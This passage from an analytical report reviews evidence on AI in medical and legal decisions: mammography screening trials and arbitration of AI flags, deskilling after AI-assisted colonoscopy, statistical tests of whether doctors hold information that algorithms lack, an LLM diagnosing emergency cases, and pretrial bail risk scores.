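MASAI is good evidence for the whole arrangement, including the triage, the marks and the experienced radiologists, but it doesn't show what the program or the radiologists would have achieved separately. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares it with a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which a program replaced one of two radiologists. The program and the remaining radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The review advises against relying on an average of the two trials'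 results because they used their programs so differently.

### A threshold that stopped working

The plan in Britain is also to replace the second reader. Kelly and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, ran the company's system on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services. The system's sensitivity was 0.541, compared with 0.437 for the first reader.

Both figures look much worse than the Swedish ones because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted every cancer that appeared, including those found at the next screening three years later. Many of these later cancers may not have been visible on the first mammogram. When the researchers counted only cancers found at the original screening, the system's sensitivity was 0.913. The longer follow-up makes the test harder, but it is also fairer to a system that might detect cancers earlier than people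 do.

The system flagged 25% of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, and a similar share of those found at the next screening. Some of this was luck, since it also flagged 5.7% of women who stayed free of cancer. It marked the exact site in 58% of the interval cancers it flagged. Its specificity was 94.3%, slightly below the first reader's 95.2% and well within the study's margin of five percentage points. That margin is very generous for a rare disease, because a fall in specificity from 95% to 90% would double the false alarms.

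The researchers then connected the system to 12 screening sites in London for about two months, without letting it influence any decision. They had set its thresholds using mammograms taken around 2016. Within two weeks, it was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%.

The system could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.98. But its scores had shifted upwards, so the old threshold flagged too many healthy women. One likely cause was new equipment. In the earlier data, the system had flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model by the same manufacturer.

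The researchers raised the thresholds, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first readers' rate. The rate at one service then fell to 6.7%, just meeting the target. A single adjustment was not enough at the other service, where the rate was still 10%, compared with 4.7% for its readers.

Recall rates exposed this problem quickly because recalls can be counted without waiting for a diagnosis. Missed cancers are much harder to monitor. The two months of data contained only 73 cancers found at screening, and the interval cancers had not yet appeared. A new scanner that lowered the scores instead of raising them would cause fewer recalls, which might look like an improvement until the missed cancers were diagnosed.

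Software updates also require new tests. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an old and a new version of one system. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers as the old one (44.5% against 45.0%). A hospital that looked only at cancers found at screening would overestimate the improvement.

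### What happened when people ruled on the machine's findings

In Britain, a case flagged by only one reader goes to arbitration, so even if the Google system sees some cancers years early, replacing the second reader with it may not lead to earlier diagnosis unless arbitrators agree with its flags. Warren and colleagues tested what arbitrators would do, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They compared the two original readers with the first reader paired with the system. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases under each centre's usual rules.

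The table gives the share of cancers flagged before arbitration, when a flag from either reader counted, and the share recalled after it:

| When the cancer came to light | Two readers: before | Two readers: after | Reader and system: before | Reader and system: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Before the next screening | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
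| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the reader and system together flagged more than twice as many of the future cancers as two readers did. Arbitration removed nearly all of that advantage. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the system and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5% respectively. The combination was as good as two readers and needed about 46% fewer initial readings, but it did not find cancers earlier.

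Arbitrators rejected 93 of the system's correct flags. Thirteen were for cancers the original process had found, 28 for interval cancers and 52 for cancers found at the next screening. They also rejected 2,307 of the system's 3,124 false flags, so they were right 96% of the time when they overruled it.

That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because delaying a cancer diagnosis and recalling a healthy woman are not equally serious mistakes. The arbitrators spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each correct flag they rejected. If a delayed diagnosis does more than 25 times as much harm as an unnecessary recall, it would have been better to accept all of those flags. Researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and the system had correctly marked at least one cancer in only 48. In the other 36, the arbitrators had good reason to dismiss what they saw, and a recall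 might not have led to the cancer. Counting only the 48 correctly marked cases would raise the ratio to about 48 to 1, which is more favourable to the arbitrators.

The arbitrators had private information because they could see earlier mammograms, which the system did not analyse. Experiments with chest X-rays have tested how useful such information is. Here, the earlier mammograms may sometimes have misled the arbitrators. About 75% of the wrongly rejected cases had earlier images, compared with roughly half of all cases that went to arbitration with the system. An arbitrator who saw no change since the last mammogram may have cleared a woman whose cancer was growing slowly.

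The system drew boxes around suspicious areas without showing its scores, so arbitrators couldn't tell a strong finding from a marginal one. The wrongly rejected cases also averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.12 for healthy women. At the end, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the system. The arbitrators' more serious mistakes came from rejecting good advice, while trials that give doctors deliberately wrong advice study the danger of too much trust.

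Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box, telling readers afterwards which flags turned out to be cancer, or sending the most confident flags straight to recall. Direct recall would bypass arbitrators in the cases where their judgement adds least. It needs testing on new cases before anyone adopts it, because a threshold that selects reliable flags at one centre may not do so at another.

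The saving in work also depends on the centre. Arbitrations rose by 142% where only disagreements went to arbitration and by 22% where every flagged case did. If an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reading time still fell by 36% and 44% respectively.

EDITH, a large British trial, is now testing AI as a second reader in live screening. Unlike studies of old mammograms, the trial can show whether doctors are able to confirm cancers years sooner, because they will examine a woman at once when arbitrators accept an early flag.

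### Adenoma detection rates

None of these studies shows how years of working with a machine affect the readers' own skill. The best-known evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Programs can now analyse the video during the examination and draw a box around a suspected growth.

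The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. If a doctor examines 200 patients and finds adenomas in 56, the rate is 28%. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Unlike sensitivity, the adenoma detection rate does not require knowing what the doctor missed, so a hospital can calculate it as soon as laboratory results arrive.

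However, a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three in the same patient scores as well as one who finds all four. The detection rate also depends on the patients. In the Polish study described below, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell from 70% to 40%, the rate would fall from about 30% to 23% without any change in skill.

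### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using a detection program in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years. After the program arrived, a computer switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still performed some examinations without it.

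The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the program was introduced with those from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Budzyń and colleagues think, plausibly, that the doctors had come to rely on the program and paid less attention without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while they used a detection program, and another in which doctors reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected help from a computer.

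But the study compares two periods and has no group of centres that went without the program, so other changes between the periods could also be responsible. In particular, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without the program, rose from 795 to 1,382.

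In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. This is possible, but the count covers only diagnostic examinations, and since screening had stopped, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. A change in the patients seems at least as likely, because people from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas than the patients the centres had previously fitted in.

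The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of patients. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been the most direct sign of less careful work.

The detection rate in examinations with the program was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before the program was introduced, although that difference could be chance. The data fit two explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rate both with and without the program. Or the doctors may have lost skill or attention, and the program made up for only part of the loss.

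Two other results suggest that the harm, if there was any, was limited. The number of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which may be regression to the mean, since three unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary results.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. Although the difference hardly matters to a patient examined on a day without the program, it matters a lot to the hospital, which could correct a habit much faster than it could rebuild a skill.

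If the decline is real, it may also bias other trials in which the same doctors work with and without a program. Relying on the program may make their unassisted work worse, which would make the program look more helpful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues raise this concern about colonoscopy trials. It could also apply to MASAI, whose radiologists read for both groups.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without a detection program, then with one, then without it again. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo also worked on the Polish study.

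The trial used a different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| | Before the program | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. Individually, six doctors did worse in the last phase than in the first, five did better and two did about the same.

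This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth in the last phase were 0.93 times their original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall in their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the program while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. And the measure excludes growths smaller than 5 mm, where a loss of attention might show first.

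The studies also differ in timing, since the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without the program, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the program. If so, both results could be right, and the danger would be greatest in hospitals where the program is usually available but sometimes fails.

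The inexperienced doctors are harder to judge. On average, their last phase came about 17 months after their first, and they would normally have improved in that time. A loss of skill from using the program could have cancelled out part of that improvement. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Sánchez's review classifies the Polish finding as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right. Together, the two studies give a hospital reason to check its own doctors, but not to expect a six-point decline.

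### What to measure without the tool

Suppose a department has a detection rate of 28% before it buys a program that adds 8 percentage points, about the average in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. A few years later, the doctors' unassisted rate has fallen to 22%, so they reach 30% with the program. The department's records show an improvement from 28% to 30%, and nobody notices that the doctors have become worse until the program breaks down.

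To notice a fall in doctors' unassisted detection rate, the department needs the rate from before the program was installed and regular measurements afterwards. It could switch the program off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, so that doctors can't choose which patients to examine without it. It should also record each patient's age, sex and reason for the examination, the time spent inspecting the bowel, and the total number of adenomas. A hospital group could install the program at its sites in random order. Comparing them with sites still waiting for it would show whether rates were falling everywhere, for example because a national screening programme had stopped.

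A department needs about 800 unassisted examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. If one doctor does only 100 in each period, the margin of error for that doctor's change is about 12 percentage points either way. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 in the first period. A department can therefore monitor its doctors as a group within a reasonable time, but it would need years to judge most of them individually.

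Patients examined on days without the program may also be harmed. If the program adds 8 percentage points to the adenoma detection rate, about 64 of 800 unassisted patients would leave with no adenoma found when the program would have helped find one. A department has to weigh that against the value of catching a decline that might affect everyone.

Unassisted performance is easier to measure in mammography because an image can be read twice, and each reader can record a verdict before seeing any of the machine's output. MASAI's radiologists looked at each image without the program's marks, but they had already seen its risk score, so their reading was not unassisted.

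Even a properly recorded first verdict may understate a reader's skill, because a reader who expects help may search less carefully. The PERFORMS test could provide a comparison if readers continue to take it without AI. A reader whose everyday first verdicts get worse while their PERFORMS scores hold steady has probably become less attentive, and might need shorter sessions or more reading without AI. If both get worse, the reader needs retraining.

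## Emergency doctors and X-ray readers: testing for knowledge the algorithm lacks

Emergency doctors often have information that a risk score lacks, because they can examine patients and ask questions. This is a common argument for letting them override the score, but it holds only if that information improves their decisions. A doctor might notice things that have no bearing on the outcome, and acting on them would just add noise. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that can distinguish these situations without a record of what the doctor noticed.

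### Why a less accurate expert can still help

Comparing the doctor's accuracy with the score's won't show whether the doctor knows something the algorithm doesn't. Alur and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which an outcome Y depends on X, which both the algorithm and the expert know, and on U, which only the expert knows. Without random noise, Y = X + U.

Suppose Y, which measures how ill a patient will become, is the sum of X and U. X comes from laboratory results and is either −3 or +3. U comes from talking to the patient and is either −1 or +1. All four combinations are equally common. The algorithm sees only X, so it can do no better than predict X, and it is always off by 1. A doctor knows both X and U but counts each as only one point up or down, and so is always off by 2. For example, if X is +3 and U is +1, the true value is 4 and the doctor predicts 2.

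The doctor is clearly the worse predictor, but the two predictions together give the exact answer. When X is +3, the doctor predicts 2 if U is +1 and 0 if U is −1. Anyone who knows X can therefore work out U from the doctor's prediction and add it to X.

A second doctor ignores U and predicts +1 or −1 from X alone. This doctor is also off by 2 on average, but the predictions are useless to anyone who already has X. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would consider the two doctors equally bad and might replace both.

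To tell them apart, Alur and colleagues test this hypothesis:

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Here Ŷ is the expert's prediction, ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". Under the hypothesis, if two patients have the same X, the expert's predictions don't help to guess which will have the worse outcome. The hypothesis holds for the second doctor but not the first. Strong evidence against the hypothesis means that the expert has information that no algorithm could extract from X.

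### Swapping the doctors' decisions

If two patients have identical inputs and the doctors have no useful private information, it is a matter of chance which patient gets which decision. Exchanging the two decisions should then do no harm on average. The test works as follows:

1. Pair patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the doctors' mistakes across all the pairs.
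3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' decisions but leave their outcomes alone. Count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and find how often the shuffled decisions do better than the real ones.

In symbols, the result is:

τ = (1/K) × Σ 1[F(Dₖ) < F(D₀)]

K is the number of shuffles, D₀ is the real data, Dₖ is the data after shuffle k, and F counts mistakes. The bracketed term is 1 if the shuffled data contain fewer mistakes than the real data and 0 if they contain more, and a coin toss settles ties. A small τ means that doctors without private information would rarely make so few mistakes by luck.

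In a hypothetical pair, patients A and B have the same blood pressure, pulse and laboratory results. The doctors admit A and send B home. A then needs urgent treatment to stop a bleed, and B recovers without any. The doctors made no mistakes, but swapping their decisions would create two, by sending A home and admitting B unnecessarily. If B had needed the treatment instead of A, the doctors would have made two mistakes, and the swap would remove both. If both patients received the same decision, or both had the same outcome, the swap would not change the number of mistakes.

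Therefore, only pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ matter. In the smallest run that Alur and colleagues report, 6 of 100 pairs met this condition, and the doctors were right in 5 of them. Each shuffle is equivalent to tossing six coins. The shuffled decisions are better than the doctors' if all six pairs come out right (probability 1/64) and equally good if exactly five do (probability 6/64). Counting half the ties gives 4/64, or 6.3%, and the researchers' 1,000 shuffles gave 6.1%. Six useful pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, so the researchers also ran the test with more pairs.

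### Patients with internal bleeding

The data came from 3,617 patients who arrived with bleeding in the digestive tract at three hospitals in one American health system between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The study compared their decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for signs such as low haemoglobin, low blood pressure and fainting. The score uses nine facts and runs from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

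The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned with more bleeding within 30 days. By this standard, about 42% of patients needed admission.

| Who to admit | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
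| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule, admitting only patients with scores above 7, isn't the best one for patients because it would have sent home about 410 of the roughly 1,520 who needed a bed, while the doctors sent home about 15. The guideline threshold is a fairer comparison. It would have avoided about 190 unnecessary admissions but sent home perhaps 15 more patients who needed a bed than the doctors did. (Counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.) Many hospitals might accept that trade-off, so the score is at least competitive with the doctors.

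The doctors nevertheless passed the test easily. Among 500 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 21 swaps would have added mistakes and 2 would have removed them. If the doctors had no useful private information, each of those 23 swaps would have been equally likely to add or remove mistakes, and the chance of a result at least this favourable to the doctors would have been about 1 in 30,000. With 1,000 identical pairs, 42 swaps would have added mistakes and 2 would have removed them.

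This result holds no matter how someone weighs missed patients against unnecessary admissions, because every swap that changes the number of mistakes adds or removes one of each.

The doctors' advantage is unlikely to come just from seeing exact measurements, such as the haemoglobin level, which the score converts into a few broad bands. When Alur and colleagues matched patients on the exact values instead, the 500 closest pairs still favoured the doctors by 23 to 3, although this test is less rigorous because no two patients had identical values. A more plausible explanation is that doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The score leaves this out, and a hospital's electronic record may too.

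The test gives strong evidence that the doctors have useful information the algorithm lacks, but much weaker evidence about how useful it is. The doctors correctly told patients apart in only 21 of 500 pairs, partly because they admitted nearly everyone. To benefit, a hospital would still need a way to use their judgement without accepting all their unnecessary admissions.

### Doubts about the bleeding study

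The most serious doubt is that the doctors' decisions may have affected the outcomes. If doctors admit one of two identical patients and send the other home, the first might get urgent treatment partly because they are in hospital, while the second recovers without it. The data would then show a correct admission and a correct discharge, as though the doctors had known which patient was sicker.

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for such effects. They note that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on treatment. They also recorded discharged patients who came back, which reduces the problem of selective labels, though they could not track returns to hospitals outside the system. These are good reasons to think the bias is limited, but they don't remove it. A hospital could ask specialists to judge from the records whether each patient had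 needed treatment, without telling them who was admitted.

Doctors may also have aims other than predicting these outcomes. If a doctor admits a frail patient because nobody at home can look after them, the test may count this as a mistake. Alur and colleagues therefore warn against treating a failed test as a recommendation to automate. A test may also fail only because there were too few useful pairs.

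Pairing becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows. With nine coarse inputs, the researchers could find 1,000 identical pairs, but when they paired almost everyone, 265 of the 1,808 pairs didn't match exactly. If patients in a pair differ, doctors may have treated them differently because of X, and the two possible assignments of the decisions are no longer equally likely. With L pairs and K shuffles, Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm at significance level α is at most:

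α + [1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ] + 1/(K + 1)

Here ε is the largest gap in any pair between 50% and the true probability of either assignment. It is zero if the patients in each pair are identical. But if the true probability in each of 500 pairs could be as high as 50.1%, the middle term is 0.39, and a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate could have a rate as high as 44%.

Adding more patients makes the closest matches better only slowly. With d inputs, the distance between the closest patients shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of patients. Halving the distance with nine inputs therefore takes about 2⁹, or 512, times as many patients. An X-ray image has many thousands of pixels, so exact matching is infeasible.

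### Cases that no model can tell apart

The next method replaces identical patients with patients whom a chosen set of models can't tell apart. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, call a group of cases S indistinguishable if, for every model f in the set:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Cov is covariance, which is zero when a model's predictions have no linear relationship with the outcomes, and α is a small tolerance, not a significance level. A model may be very good at sorting patients into groups, but its predictions are of almost no further use within a group. If a doctor's predictions still go up and down with the outcome there, the doctor is contributing something that the models don't.

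Alur and colleagues then use the doctor's answer to adjust the prediction separately in each group. They prove that the average squared error in each group will be at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α lower than that of any model in the set, where Cov(Y, Ŷ) is the covariance between the outcomes and the doctor's predictions in that group. If the doctor's answer adds no information, the adjustment is zero. This differs from learning to defer, in which a model learns which cases to hand over to a person.

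They applied the method to 500 chest X-rays and eight leading models from a public competition. One task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. A majority vote of five radiologists served as ground truth, and three other radiologists took the test. Overall, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But all eight models gave the same answer, "yes", for 148 patients, or 29.6% of the total. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't, which gives these counts:

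| | Collapses flagged, out of 106 | Others cleared, out of 42 | Right answers, out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that human judgement can improve predictions for this group, which makes up nearly 30% of patients. They measure improvement by the correlation between answers and outcomes, which is zero for anyone who says "yes" to everybody, but the number of right answers hardly rises. Radiologist 1 cleared 18 of the models' false alarms but also cleared 17 patients who had the condition, so a hospital whose priority is avoiding missed collapses would prefer the models.

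The radiologists' answers are more useful for adjusting a probability. About 72% of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung. The figure was 79% among those Radiologist 1 flagged and 49% among those the radiologist cleared. Using these two figures instead of 72% for everyone lowers the Brier score from 0.203 to 0.187. This is a reduction of 0.016, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.012.

Two features of the study weaken the case for keeping a radiologist. Other radiologists decided the correct answers, so some of the apparent skill may be habits the profession shares. The three radiologists also saw only the X-ray, so what they noticed and all eight models missed was in the image, and a better model might learn to use it.

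The same paper includes an example with a much larger set of models. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room, a game where players solve puzzles to get out, and guessed which groups had succeeded. An algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, while the best of four sets of people was right 67.3% of the time. The researchers had built the algorithm so that no simple decision tree could improve on it much, but among groups it scored similarly, people's guesses still helped predict which had succeeded. The algorithm used 33 features of each photograph while people saw the whole photograph, which makes this result less surprising.

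### Radiologists who saw the machine's answer

Alur and colleagues used a formula to combine people's answers with the algorithm's. Hospitals more often show the algorithm's output to the doctor and let the doctor combine it with their own judgement. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients.

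The radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities from chest X-rays. Sometimes they also had an algorithm's estimates, sometimes the patient's clinical history, and sometimes both. The algorithm used only the image. For ground truth, the researchers used the average estimate of five experienced chest specialists who had the history.

The algorithm's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its estimates with those of radiologists who had seen the patients' histories but not the algorithm's estimates reached 0.88. The radiologists therefore knew something useful that the algorithm didn't. This probably included the histories, which brought their estimates about 4% closer to the ground truth. Some of that small gain may only reflect closer agreement with the specialists who set the ground truth, since they had read the same notes.

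Showing radiologists the algorithm's estimates did not improve their performance on average, although they did take the estimates into account, moving their own about 18% closer to the algorithm's. The estimates helped when the algorithm was confident that an abnormality was absent, and hurt when its estimate was in the middle of the range.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes, using a model of how people revise a probability. It works with odds, so that a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1:

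log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the algorithm's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the algorithm's output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b = d = 1 and count only what the algorithm added to their own knowledge. The radiologists gave the algorithm far too little weight, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. They also treated its output as independent of their own evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray.

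For example, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of an abnormality at 50%. The algorithm's output, taken by itself, is four times as likely when the abnormality is present as when it is absent. The radiologist's estimate should rise to 80% if the algorithm has detected something the radiologist missed, but stay at 50% if it has only responded to the same shadow. With the estimated weights, the radiologist says 59% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

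Radiologists who give the algorithm too little weight still move in the right direction, so this error would not by itself make them worse than they were without it. Counting the same shadow twice, once in their own reading and once in the algorithm's, can make them worse. The researchers calculate that it would be best to give most cases to either the radiologist or the algorithm alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the algorithm's answer.

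Better training might change that. These radiologists had seen only fifty examples of the algorithm's output before they began, and the algorithm dates from 2019. A hospital could also collect the radiologist's estimate first and then use a formula to combine it with the algorithm's, as researchers did with the face examiners. Agarwal and colleagues caution that radiologists who know about the formula might change what they report, for instance by exaggerating to make sure their view counts.

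### When the algorithm reads the notes

Whether an expert has private information depends on what the algorithm receives. A doctor who asks about blood thinners gets information that the Glasgow-Blatchford score doesn't use. A language model given the patient's whole record has that information too, if someone wrote it down. As records become fuller and models use more of them, the doctor's private information shrinks.

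Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*, compared doctors with a model on records of this kind. They used 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced specialists in internal medicine each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages of a patient's visit. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who or what had produced them, and could rarely tell. The table gives the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it:

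| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, after a nurse's first assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1 was right in 51 cases, one doctor in 42 and the other in 38. Its lead over the better doctor had almost disappeared by admission, when the record was much fuller.

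This is good evidence that o1 made better use of the same text, especially when there was little of it. But it isn't evidence about private information, because the two doctors had none. They worked from the same text as the model and never met the patients (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, preprint, 2024).

The text also contained a great deal of human judgement. The first stage included the nurse's notes and a presumptive diagnosis. Later stages added the treating doctors' accounts of the patient's history, their physical examinations and their reasoning about what was wrong. If a hospital let the model make the diagnosis and stopped having doctors examine patients, the model would lose some of the information it relied on.

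Several scientists raised objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that the task was to give a second opinion, not to manage a patient in real time. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency decisions are often about how urgently to treat someone and where to send them. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London objected that the model had no images, no heart tracings and no patient in front of it. This limits what the study can show about emergency care, but the doctors in the comparison had the same restriction.

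Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that there was no analysis of where the model fails. Its mistakes might be concentrated among older patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms, but there were only 25 mistakes on arrival, too few to tell. A hospital deciding when doctors should override the model needs to know in which cases to distrust it.

Xing also suspects that doctors defer to AI without realising it. In another of the paper's experiments, on managing patients, the typical score was 41% for doctors who used the older model GPT-4, 42% for GPT-4 alone and 34% for doctors without it. But similar scores don't show that the doctors copied the model. On a set of diagnostic cases in the same paper, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors who used it 76% and doctors without it 74%, so those doctors seem to have made too little use of it, like Agarwal's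 radiologists.

The o1-preview model scored 89% on the management cases, 55 points more than doctors without AI. As allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, this gap can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better than doctors. One reason is that the doctors' scores came from an earlier study, so nobody graded the two sets of answers side by side. The emergency comparison is more convincing because the two graders worked blind, although they had also decided which diagnoses were correct.

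On a set of teaching cases, o1-preview typically listed 92% of the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss, which was not significantly more than doctors listed. Both models date from late 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer ones to do at least as well.

### Testing a doctor against a language model

A hospital that uses such a model can still test whether its doctors have useful knowledge that the model lacks. No two patients have identical notes, but Alur and colleagues point out that X can be the algorithm's prediction instead of its inputs. When they paired the bleeding patients by score alone, the doctors came out ahead by 21 to 3 across 500 pairs, almost the same result as before.

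The hospital could therefore pair patients that the model gave the same probability of, say, a blood clot in the lung. The treating doctor would record a yes or no before seeing the model's estimate, and a later review of the full record would establish who had a clot. This design also avoids the main weakness of the bleeding study, because a doctor's opinion doesn't affect whether a clot is already there. The opinion may affect who gets a scan, so the hospital would need to follow up the patients the doctor cleared as carefully as the others.

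Passing this test would show that the doctor can improve on that model. The doctor might have information the model lacks, or might only have read the notes better, an advantage the next version of the model could remove. The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the model's inputs.

The test would need a fair number of patients. If the doctor were right in 80% of the pairs that matter, about 20 such pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that the doctor knows something the algorithm doesn't. In the bleeding study, 23 of 500 pairs mattered, and at that rate the hospital would need about 435 pairs in total to get those 20. If the doctor were right in only 60%, it would need roughly 3,500 in total, which might take a single department years to collect.

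## Bail judges: measuring whether overrides help

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require money bail, or order detention. Steging and Zbiegień (2026) report in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* that more than two-thirds of the people in American jails are waiting for trial and are presumed innocent by law.

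Many courts now show the judge a risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommends detention for defendants with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges may override its recommendation for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining, overriding it in 18% of all cases.

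The judges' report also contains information that the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's address, a description of the charge and a court officer's opinion. Judges usually decide based on this report, before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, so a judge with useful information the tool lacks could add a lot.

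### Selective labels

A court learns how a defendant behaves after release only if a judge releases them. In the 90,732 Pennsylvania cases that Steging and Zbiegień analysed, only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear in court, because the rest were in jail. That figure is not evidence of how they would have behaved if released. This problem, known as selective labels, can reverse the result of a simple comparison.

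Suppose a judge handles 100 defendants, 80 with low scores and 20 with high ones. Following the algorithm would mean releasing the 80 and detaining the 20. The judge also releases 80 people, but detains 10 of those with low scores and releases 10 of those with high scores. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again:

| | Judge released | Committed misconduct | Judge detained | Would have committed misconduct |
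|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 70 | 7 | 10 | Unknown |
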